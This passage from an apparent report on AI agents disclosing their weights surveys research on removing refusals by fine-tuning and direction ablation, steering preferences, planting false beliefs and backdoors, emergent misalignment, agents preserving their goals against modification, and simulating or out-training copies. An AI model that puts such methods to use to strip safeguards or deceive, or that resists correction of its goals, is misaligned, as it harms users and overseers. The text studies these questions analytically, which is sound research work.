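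All 21 models had a worst score above 0.74, including five that researchers had specially hardened. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller test with one of the attacks, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. The final scores don't always reflect the attack's effect, since one Mistral model already scored 0.64 before any tampering.

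Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, its researchers studied a much richer attacker, whom they assumed to have technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0%. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

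The second kind of training achieved much less than the first. Scores on biology tests rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing, but the altered model still did worse than o3, OpenAI's strongest comparison model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. It did about as well as o3 on a set of outside tests. In hacking, its small gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and without hints it solved none of the exercises that simulate an attack on a network. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group judged the altered model to be below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. For biology, "High" means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

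OpenAI was judging its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to publish. Wallace and colleagues also say they may have underestimated an attacker, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text. Still, the two results show that a recipient can remove an agent's refusals cheaply but would find it hard to add major new abilities, even with a large budget. An agent considering disclosure should therefore mainly worry about what it can already do.

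### Whether the altered copy stays capable

An altered copy is only useful to an attacker if it can still do the work. The studies measured this in different ways.

| Study and model | Measure of ability | Effect of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | General knowledge | 3 to 5 points lower |
| Guo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | General knowledge | 14 to 16 points lower |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, Llama 3 | Biology relevant to weapons | No significant change |
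| Dombrowski and colleagues, Llama 3 | Quality of answers to trivia questions | Typically 10 to 30 points lower |
| Hossain and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, no limit on damage | Harder general knowledge | From 59% to 18% |
| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | Science questions | Roughly unchanged |

Fine-tuning often damages a model's abilities somewhat, and a trainer who maximises only compliance can wreck them, so Hossain and colleagues limited the damage they would accept. A copy that agrees to everything but gets most of it wrong is little use to a criminal. Dombrowski and colleagues found a smaller drop in answer quality in larger models, and OpenAI's result suggests that a skilled trainer can avoid most of the drop. On this evidence, the damage from clumsy retraining would protect the most capable agents least.

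Removing safeguards has also become easier for people who don't know how to train models. In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested free software that alters a model's weights directly instead of training it further. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report, reports that the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused.

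The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. These are his own figures, and a download doesn't show that anyone misused the model. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Meta declined to comment.

### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Some companies that keep their weights secret still let customers fine-tune their models. A customer uploads examples, the company trains a private version on its own servers, and the customer can use that version but never receives its weights. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), the companies run classifiers over the uploaded data before training and reject it if too much looks harmful.

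Such screening has not been enough. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning. The models had refused almost every harmful request, with harmfulness scores of at most 6%, but after fine-tuning they all scored above 80%. A fuller paper from the same project, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), reports that as few as ten harmful examples can remove refusals almost completely. The companies may have improved their screening since these tests.

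Safety training that a short course of further training can undo is therefore fragile wherever the model runs. Keeping the weights secret does little to protect it if outsiders can submit training data.

However, a company that runs the model itself has defences that don't work on downloaded weights. Murphy and colleagues say that a simple filter on the model's replies would have blocked the attacks they used on closed models, though not more sophisticated ones. The company can also close a customer's account or delete the altered version. An agent could therefore limit the damage by offering only de facto white-box access, with any fine-tuning done on a host's machines. The recipient could still find out what the agent can do without its refusals, and the host could delete the altered version after the test.

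### The cost of altered copies

Retraining a copy of an agent doesn't change the agent's own behavior. But if the agent keeps training on its own work, harmless examples could weaken safeguards that the recipient had inspected, without either party intending it.

An agent whose weights are disclosed loses control over how others use its abilities. Before disclosure, someone who wanted its help with a fraud had to persuade it, and it could refuse, warn the target or stop answering. Afterwards, they can retrain a copy in private to comply. Choosing an honest recipient reduces this risk but does not remove it. The recipient might accidentally weaken the safeguards while fine-tuning a copy for a harmless job, then offer it to customers who discover that it now helps with harmful requests.

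A recipient could also use a modified copy to impersonate the agent, or show outsiders the copy's worst replies as proof of the agent's character. Outsiders who have seen only the replies couldn't detect the modification by comparing hashes of the weights.

An agent that sells its own work may also lose customers by disclosing its weights to them. If a translation agent discloses its weights to a publisher, the publisher can run a copy without paying the agent, and can use further training to remove any reluctance the copy has about working unpaid. This loss matters even to a completely selfish agent.

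The harm that altered copies do to other people, however, is a loss to the agent only if the agent cares about it, meaning that it would give something up to prevent that harm. Let H be the harm that the agent expects altered copies to do to others, and let c be the amount it would give up to prevent one unit of that harm. The loss to the agent is then c × H.

Suppose a deal is worth 100 to an agent, the other party insists on seeing the agent's weights, and H is 400. An agent with c = 0.5 counts the harm to others as a loss of 200, so it should turn the deal down. An indifferent agent, with c = 0, counts no loss from that harm and accepts. An agent that wants to cause harm has a negative c, so it would count the altered copies as a benefit.

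In this example, the well-meaning agent refuses to disclose its weights and the indifferent one agrees, although the recipient would be safer dealing with the well-meaning agent. A recipient that took willingness to risk this particular harm as a sign of good intentions would be misled.

The argument depends on H being large, and often it won't be. H should include only the harm that disclosure adds. As with adversarial inputs, disclosure adds little if the agent runs on a model that anyone can already download. Wallace and colleagues made a similar comparison when they asked how much gpt-oss would add to existing open models, but they warned against relying on it alone. A series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can add up to a large increase. H is also smaller for a weak agent, since a copy without safeguards can't provide information that the model lacks. It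 is largest for an agent with rare and dangerous abilities.

A well-meaning agent might also have reasons to accept the harm from altered copies. The deal could help other people, for example by ending a dispute between two companies that would otherwise hurt their employees, and the agent would have to weigh that benefit against that harm. It might also trust the recipient to guard the weights well, which lowers H, but not to zero.

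It is uncertain whether any current AI system cares about harm in this sense, but the same calculation applies to developers deciding whether to publish a model. A person close to Meta, quoted by the Financial Times, said the company does not release models it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce the danger. A developer that did not care what strangers did with its model would not have this reason to withhold it.

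## Editing a model's goals

Someone who strips the safeguards from a copy of an agent changes which requests it will accept. They may also want to change its goals, meaning the outcomes it reliably acts to bring about across situations. For example, a purchasing agent that used to look for the best price might now look for reasons to buy from one seller. Most goals are steps towards something else, but an agent pursues a final goal for its own sake.

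### Why an agent would count a new goal as a loss

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their goals from modification, whatever those goals are. Omohundro (2009) gave the example in *AGI-08 Talk* of an agent that loves books until an arsonist talks it into burning them. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted before.

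Suppose an agent's final goal is to have as many trees as possible, and it expects to plant 1,000 next year. Someone offers to change its goal to selling timber. With the new goal it would plant 100 trees and fell 400, a net loss of 300. The agent still has the old goal when it decides, so it compares 1,000 with −300 and refuses. The altered agent's satisfaction with its timber sales would not affect this decision.

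Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this reason for keeping one's goals "goal-content integrity". He considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival for software agents, because a program that can copy itself exactly loses little when one copy stops running, as long as others with the same goals carry on.

Bostrom also describes situations in which an agent would choose to change its goals, and one of them bears on disclosure. If potential partners don't trust an agent to keep its side of a bargain, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them verify the change. Suppose a partner would pay for 500 extra trees if it trusted the tree-planting agent, and keeping the promise would reduce the total by 50. Coming to care about promises would then add 450 trees, so the change would serve the agent's old goal.

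Omohundro's talk describes a harsher version, credited to Carl Shulman, in which an agent adds a desire for retribution to its goals and reveals this to others to deter them from harming it. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds cases of weak agents. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed.

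Some philosophers deny that a rational agent has to preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. For example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day and no longer has a goal to fail at on the second. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up something she needs to get it.

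The critic's reply seems right for any agent that judges its options by what will happen to the wall. In the same discussion, the paper's author accepted that AI systems might preserve their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality, for example because developers tend to build agents that judge the future by their present values.

There is also some evidence from language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used their choices to work out a score, or utility, for each outcome. It then added outcomes in which one of the model's own preferences would later be reversed. Larger models were less willing to accept the reversal of preferences they held strongly. According to the paper, this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

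### What a goal is in a trained network

Nobody writes a language model's goals into it as a formula. Training adjusts billions of weights until the model behaves well enough, and any goal that results is spread through those weights. Omohundro, by contrast, assumes that an agent has a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and that it is physically stored somewhere, so anyone with access could replace it.

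*Utility Engineering* summarises a model's choices as utilities. These fit the choices of larger models better and can be estimated from the models' activations, so something inside the network corresponds to them, but there may not be one place where an editor could change them.

A model may also have different preferences depending on the role it is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured which tasks Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, prefers. When a prompt told it to play an evil character, with no change to its weights, its preferences correlated slightly negatively with its usual ones (−0.15).

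### Adding and removing a direction

Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs. Let h be the list of activations at one point in the network, v a direction, which is another list of the same length, and α the strength of the push. Adding the direction gives

h′ = h + αv

To remove a direction, the editor projects it out. If u is a direction of length 1, then

h′ = h − (u·h)u

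The dot product u·h multiplies the matching numbers in the direction u and the activations h and adds up the results, which measures how far h points along u. Suppose h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0). Adding 2u to h gives (5, 4). Removing the direction means subtracting (u·h)u, and since u·h is 3, this gives (0, 4). The second number stays the same in both cases, which is why steering can in principle change one thing and leave the rest alone.

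*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) uses a formula that can either strengthen a direction in a model's activations or remove it. The formula, h′ = h + (α − u·h)u, sets the amount of the activations h along the unit direction u to α, whatever it was before. If u is (1, 0), activations of (3, 4) become (5, 4) with α = 5 and (0, 4) with α = 0. If the activations start at (−1, 4), adding 2u gives (1, 4), but the formula with α = 5 still gives (5, 4).

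The editor has to find a direction that corresponds to something useful. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published a method for finding directions that correspond to character traits, which they called persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It collects activations from replies that show the trait and from replies that don't, averages each group and subtracts the second average from the first. If the averages are (5, 1) and (2, 1), the persona vector is (3, 0). Adding the vector brings out the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait, including when fine-tuning introduced it by accident.

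Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on one direction in their internal activations. Removing that direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

Steering normally happens each time the model runs, but a recipient can make it permanent. Adding the same list of numbers every time has the same effect as changing a constant in the network, so the recipient can save the edit in its copy and share that copy as an ordinary model.

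Strong steering damages other behaviour. *Why Steering Works* (2026) distinguishes a model's leaning towards a concept from its competence at the task. If the task is to write a restaurant review, the leaning is how positive the review is, and the competence is whether it is a readable review. Steering that increases the leaning but reduces competence often produces incoherent text. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), researchers steered a model to follow its standing instructions over the user's. When they steered too strongly, the model wrote phrases such as "you have long since stopped" and never answered the question.

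### Redirecting an agent in a maze

The clearest attempt to edit the goal of an agent that acts in an environment comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It studied a small network of 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a video game maze. During training the cheese was always in or near the top right-hand corner. When Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, so it had learned two goals that had led to the same area during training.

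Whether the network went to the cheese or the corner depended partly on the maze. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the two routes divide was right 82.4% of the time.

Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 32,768 activations arranged in 128 grids. They inspected the grids by eye and found 11 whose activations marked the position of the cheese. To test whether these grids affected behaviour, they replaced the activations in them with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

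They then set a single activation in one of these grids to a high value, and the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the cheese. This worked less well when the target was further from the agent's usual path to the top right-hand corner. Editing all 11 grids helped slightly. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have used information about the cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

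The researchers also built steering vectors, including a "cheese vector", which was the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a separate vector for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, while subtracting that one changed nothing. When the researchers combined the two successful edits, both effects appeared.

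These edits are the best evidence that someone with white-box access can redirect an agent without retraining it. But most of them changed where the network represented the cheese as being, or whether it registered any cheese, without changing its tendency to pursue cheese it did register. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. An agent that walks to the wrong square because it has the wrong location for the cheese has a mistaken belief, but its goal is the same. The corner edit comes closer to changing a goal, but it strengthened one that the agent already had. None of the edits gave the agent an aim it hadn't learned in training.

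### Steering what a language model prefers

Gilg and colleagues came closer to editing a preference itself. They gave Gemma-3-27B thousands of choices between two tasks, worked out a utility for each task, and fitted a simple formula to predict the utilities from the model's activations. The formula's coefficients form a direction, which they call a preference vector.

Gilg and colleagues tested whether a vector fitted to a model's default behaviour controls its choices. They showed the model two tasks, added the vector to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from the activations for the other's. The largest push was 6% of the typical size of the activations. When they pushed against a task, the model chose it about 1% of the time, and when they pushed towards it, about 99%. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The vector worked almost as well when the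 model was playing six other characters, although it had been fitted only to the default behaviour. The researchers chose the range of strengths after looking at the results, so the exact figures may overstate the effect, but that choice is unlikely to explain such a large swing.

The vector seems to stand for "preferred", not for any particular thing the model prefers. When the model was playing the evil character, pushing it along the vector in open-ended conversation made its replies more evil. In its default role, the same push changed its behaviour without measurably making it more evil. So a recipient couldn't use this vector alone to give a copy the lasting goal of enriching one seller. The recipient would also need a separate program to work out which option helps the seller and push the copy towards it at every decision, so the new goal would be in that program rather than in the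 copy.

Pushing along the vector also had the side effects of overriding the model's refusals of harmful requests and making the model less likely to raise ethical concerns.

*Constitutional Value Potentials* found a similar lack of precision in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model. The researchers looked for directions that shift how a model trades off two competing values, then applied the direction for one pair of values to requests involving a different pair. In 86% of 90 such comparisons, this moved the model's judged priorities by more than 10 points. An editor who wanted to change one trade-off would often change others too.

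### Changing what a copy believes

An attacker may not need to change an agent's goal. A purchasing agent that intends to pay its supplier will pay a thief if it falsely believes the thief's account is the supplier's.

Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method for editing facts in 2022, called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats part of the network as a lookup table. A grid of weights W takes a list of numbers k, which represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and returns another list, which carries information about it. To make the grid return a new list v* for that subject, the simplest edit is

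W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

The second term multiplies a column of numbers by a row, which produces a grid that mathematicians call rank-one. Suppose k is (1, 0), the table returns (3, 4) and the editor wants (5, 4). The edit adds 2 to a single weight. A subject with the list (0, 1) gives the same result as before, but one with the list (0.5, 1) shifts by (1, 0), half the intended change. An edit therefore also affects subjects whose lists resemble the target's. The full ROME formula reduces this effect by adjusting for the lists that the network commonly handles. A later method from the same group, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers so that an editor can change thousands of facts at once.

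Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that models edited with these methods often gave the new answer when asked directly but failed to adjust related facts. If someone edits a model to place a company's head office in Rome instead of Paris, the model may still give a French address for the company's lawyers. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially modify once a model has learned it.

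Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have had more success by training models on synthetic documents. They use a language model to write many varied texts, such as news reports and encyclopedia entries, that all treat a false claim as true. They then train the target model to predict these texts, much as its developer trained it to predict real ones. In a 2025 study, Stewart Slocum and colleagues found that this often worked better than ROME-style edits and that the beliefs carried over to related questions. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were more brittle.

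A planted belief can also act as a backdoor, staying inactive until a trigger appears. Until then, the edited copy could behave exactly like the original. Zingg and colleagues note that planting a backdoor often takes only a few poisoned documents in the training data.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The obvious way to give a copy of a model a new goal is to fine-tune it on examples of the behavior the editor wants, but models often learn more from the examples than the editor intended.

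Training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, which is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts its discovery. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws, and the model then gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice, by rewarding cheating on harmless tasks, and even by using data in which each example looks innocent.

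To measure the effect, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets. They tested each model before and after on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out questions on the subject of the training. They report each change as a share of the room for it to get worse. If a model misbehaved in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, it has used 40 of the 80 points available, a shift of 0.5. The results for five of the models, averaged over the datasets, show how much they varied:

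| Model | Average shift, eight behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in coherent answers (points) | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

For 12 of the datasets, the team also trained the models on the same prompts with good answers. This caused almost no misbehaviour, so the bad answers were responsible for it. The deception figures look large partly because the models already deceived in 46% to 70% of the test cases, which left little room to get worse. Ministral's loss of ability may explain some of its high score. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because the training method left an important part of most of its layers untouched. Its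 result therefore doesn't show that it would withstand other methods. The team trained each model only once on each dataset.

An editor who checks a copy with a short test could easily miss what has changed. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with eight standard questions. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on these questions, and 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

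Researchers disagree about why training a model on a narrow bad behaviour can make it misaligned more broadly. One explanation is that models learn many characters from the text they first train on, and narrow training strengthens a bad one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports support for this explanation in four open-weight models. The researchers used a tool that breaks activations into separate features, many of which have a recognisable subject. Misaligned training strengthened features for deception, sarcasm and manipulation and weakened features tied to safety. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and it could also return misaligned models to near their original rate of such answers. The researchers searched for web pages that activated these features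 and found stories about villains and domination.

Damage from editing a model's goals can be hard to avoid and hard to repair. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the model towards honesty raised its honesty score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, well above the original, but only cut misaligned answers to between 20.8% and 24.2%, about half the fine-tuned rate.

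In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the learning schedule to try to teach a model a narrow task without making it broadly misaligned. No run learned the task equally well while staying substantially better aligned, though they tried this with only one task.

Someone who only wants a malicious copy may not mind these side effects. They are a bigger problem for someone who wants the copy to work loyally for a new owner, because a copy that has become more deceptive may deceive that owner too.

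### Has anyone rewritten an agent's goal?

A precise edit would make a capable agent pursue a chosen outcome instead of its old one, even in situations the editor never tested, without changing its abilities or other behaviour. Nobody appears to have published such an edit. The maze network meets part of this standard, but it is tiny and its new destinations were places it already tended to go. The preference vector works on a large language model, but it marks options one at a time. Persona vectors change traits such as flattery, which are compatible with almost any goal.

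*Utility Engineering* proposes the most direct approach, which is to rewrite a model's utilities to match someone else's. The target was a simulated assembly of citizens built from US census data, and the paper reports that the method reduced the model's political bias. This shows that many stated preferences shifted at once. It is harder to tell whether the model would act on its new preferences through a long task, with money and tools at its disposal.

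The difficulty of editing a model's goals gives an agent only limited protection. A recipient of its weights can instruct a copy to serve a different aim, since language-model agents routinely take their tasks from a prompt, and can train away any refusal. The copy might still return to its old habits in situations the instructions don't cover, so instructions are less reliable than a true change of goal. They would still be good enough for many purposes, such as bidding in an auction or writing to customers.

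The same difficulty weakens Bostrom's proposal that an agent adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and show its partners that it has done so. The agent would have to edit itself precisely, and the partners would have to recognise the goal in its weights. With current methods, the edit might change more than the agent intended, and partners inspecting the result would have trouble telling a lasting commitment from a trait that disappears in a different role.

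### Edited copies as rivals and impersonators

The recipient can edit only its copy, so the original tree-planting agent keeps planting trees, and Omohundro's argument about protecting one's own goals doesn't directly apply to the copy. Given the agent's present goal, a copy matters only for its effect on the number of trees.

An unedited copy could help an AI whose goal is to get trees planted. If the recipient runs the copy on other land and it plants 300 trees, those trees count toward the original's goal. If the recipient edits the copy to buy land for logging, and it outbids the original for a site that would have held 200 trees, the original loses those 200 trees. An agent that cares only about its own bank balance has less to gain from an unedited copy, which would presumably care about its own balance and compete for the same customers.

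An edited copy is an unusually well-matched rival because it negotiates as well as the original and knows what the original learned in training. The recipient can also run as many copies as it can pay for. If an agent has spent years becoming better than its competitors at buying land, disclosing its weights to one of them gives that competitor the same skill.

The copy can also pass for the original with anyone who only exchanges messages with it. The original could sign its messages with a secret cryptographic key stored outside its weights, which a copy made from the weights alone wouldn't have. But this protects only those who check the signature. A supplier that has emailed the agent for years and recognises its writing style may never think to ask for one.

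## Predicting and practising against a copy

A recipient can also benefit from a copy without modifying it. It can try a proposal on the copy to find out how the original would probably respond, which game theorists call simulation. It can also train an opponent against the copy over thousands of games until the opponent reliably wins.

An agent that discloses its weights to win trust wants the recipient to predict that it will keep its word. But the copy also lets the recipient predict things the agent would rather keep private, such as the highest price it would pay.

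### A trust game

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses a case in which simulation helps both sides. Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects this, so she keeps her money in the bank and nobody earns anything.

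Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code. Alice can now pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in an isolated test environment and learn whether it will cooperate or steal. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| Alice's choice | The AI cooperates | The AI steals |
|---|---|---|
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Trust without checking | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Simulate, then trust only if the AI cooperates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

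If Bobble always cooperates, Alice can save $7,000 by not simulating, but if she never simulates, Bobble does better by stealing. So in the cooperative equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, both choose partly at random, with probabilities that make the other side indifferent between its options.

Let d be the probability that the AI steals. In thousands of dollars, trusting the AI without simulating it earns Alice an average of 25(1 − d) − 100d, or 25 − 125d. Simulating it first earns her 25(1 − d) − 7, or 18 − 25d. Simulating costs 7 every time and saves 100 whenever the AI would have stolen, so the two options are equal when 100d = 7, or d = 7%. Alice then gains 25 − 8.75 = 16.25, or $16,250, on average with either option.

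Let s be the probability that Alice simulates Bobble. Cooperating earns Bobble $25,000 whether or not she simulates. Stealing earns it $150,000 if she doesn't and nothing if she does, for an average of $150,000 × (1 − s). The two are equal when 1 − s = 1/6, so Alice simulates five times out of six and Bobble earns $25,000 on average. Bobble steals without being simulated, and so succeeds, in about 1.2% of deals.

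If the programmer charged $3,500 instead, the AI would steal half as often and Alice would gain about $20,600. She would still check five times out of six, and Bobble would still get $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, a small change in the cost of simulation changes the simulated player's strategy but not the simulator's, except at a limited number of threshold costs. In this game, cooperation is possible as long as simulation costs less than $20,000, and Bobble gains nothing from lowering the cost further.

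Simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation. If Alice thinks the AI, Bobble, will steal more than 72% of the time, even a $7,000 simulation isn't worth running, so she walks out and Bobble has no reason to behave better. But Kovařík and colleagues prove that when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation always creates an equilibrium that is better for both players.

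The table also shows that being predictable is worse for an AI that plans to steal than for one that plans to cooperate. If Alice would have trusted the AI without checking but simulates it instead, an AI that plans to steal loses 150, while one that plans to cooperate loses nothing. If she would otherwise have walked out, the cooperative AI gains 25 from simulation and the one that plans to steal gains nothing. This difference matters to anyone hoping to tell the two apart by their willingness to disclose.

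### Contests and secrets

An honest agent gains nothing from being predictable in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in such games simulation can't make the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off. In one of their examples, each player picks a number from 1 to N. If the numbers match, the simulated player pays the simulator 1, and otherwise the simulator pays 1. With ten numbers and no simulation, the simulated player wins 0.8 a round on average. With free simulation it loses 1 every round, and its honesty makes no difference because it has made no promise.

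Simulation can hurt both players when their cooperation depends on a secret. In one example, a player proposes a joint business that will earn each of them 100. The second player will keep its share in an account protected by a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means jail, so the first player wouldn't try to guess it, and the business goes ahead. But if the first player can easily simulate the second one choosing the password, it will steal the money. The second player foresees this and turns the business down, so neither earns the 100.

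Being predictable can also help an agent at the simulator's expense. In the payoffs below, the recipient's come first.

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient plays Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Recipient plays Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the recipient does. Without simulation, the recipient therefore expects Left and plays Down, so the recipient gets 2 and the agent gets 1. If the recipient can simulate for free, the agent can safely play Right, because the recipient will predict this and do best by playing Up. The recipient then gets 1 and the agent gets 2. In this game the recipient would prefer not to have a copy, even though it need not use one.

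In many deals, the parties must trust each other to deliver but also compete over the price. Suppose some goods cost a seller 60 and are worth 100 to a purchasing agent, and the seller won't deliver until it has seen the agent's weights. By testing a copy, the seller learns that the agent pays its bills, but also that it accepts any price below 100, so the seller asks for 99. Disclosure made the deal possible, but the seller takes 39 of the 40 that the deal is worth. The agent would have kept more by winning trust some other way, for example by paying a deposit that cost it 10 and then settling on a price of 80.

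If the agent had already adopted a firm rule of refusing any price above 65, the seller would learn from the copy that bargaining was pointless, and its best option would be to accept 65. Being predictable therefore helps an agent that chose its policy knowing others would read it, but hurts one whose recipient is reading habits left over from training. Adopting such a rule is hard because the agent would have to edit itself precisely. Kovařík and colleagues also assume that a simulator always makes its best response to what it sees, so the strategy would fail against a seller that refused on principle to deal with stubborn agents.

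### Choices the recipient cannot predict

In the trust game, Alice's programmer learns exactly what the AI will do. A language model's weights give a probability for each possible next token, and the program running the model usually picks one using random numbers that don't come from the weights. Someone with the weights could therefore learn how likely an agent is to cheat without learning whether it will cheat this time.

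*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference can eliminate the benefit of simulation. In the paper's version, Bob's robot asks Alice for a $100,000 loan. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it steals the money, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn the probability that the robot will cooperate.

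Bob might start with a robot that always cooperates, but one that cooperates 99% of the time earns him more, and Alice would still expect to gain $18,800 by trusting it. Bob can keep lowering the probability to 100/120, or 83.3%, where her expected gain reaches zero. Alice has already spent the $2,000 on simulating by the time she has the result, so she has no reason to refuse the loan at that point. But she can foresee that simulating would leave her $2,000 worse off, so she never simulates and refuses the loan, which puts them back where they started.

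Simulation works again if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose a safer arrangement earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it steals. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice will choose this arrangement over full trust. That would be worse for Bob, so he keeps the rate at about 88%. Alice's expected gain from full trust is then about $5,900, enough to pay for the simulation.

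Bob is still tempted to send a robot that always steals, in case Alice doesn't simulate it. In equilibrium he does this 8% of the time, because at that rate simulating saves Alice an average of $2,000 (8% of $25,000), which is exactly what it costs. Both still profit on average.

This works only if the robot can't tell whether Alice trusts it fully or partially. Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the probabilities can't make both players better off if the robot sees Alice's choice before it acts. This is a serious limitation for agents that manage money, because they usually know how much they have.

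Randomness that the simulator can't predict also protects secrets. If the owner of the joint business account draws the password at random, a copy of the owner's weights won't reveal it. An agent that has disclosed its weights should therefore use an outside source of random numbers for passwords and keys instead of making them up itself.

### Practising against a Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, a much stronger player that was then the best publicly available Go program. Go is a board game in which two players place stones to control territory and capture groups of stones by surrounding them.

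KataGo became strong by playing against itself. The researchers' program, which they call the adversary, started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When the adversary planned ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions and moved to a stronger one each time it was winning often enough, which was possible because KataGo's developers publish every stage of its training. An agent that disclosed its weights again after every update would give attackers a similar series of versions to train against.

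The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means choosing moves without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that prevented these early passes, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

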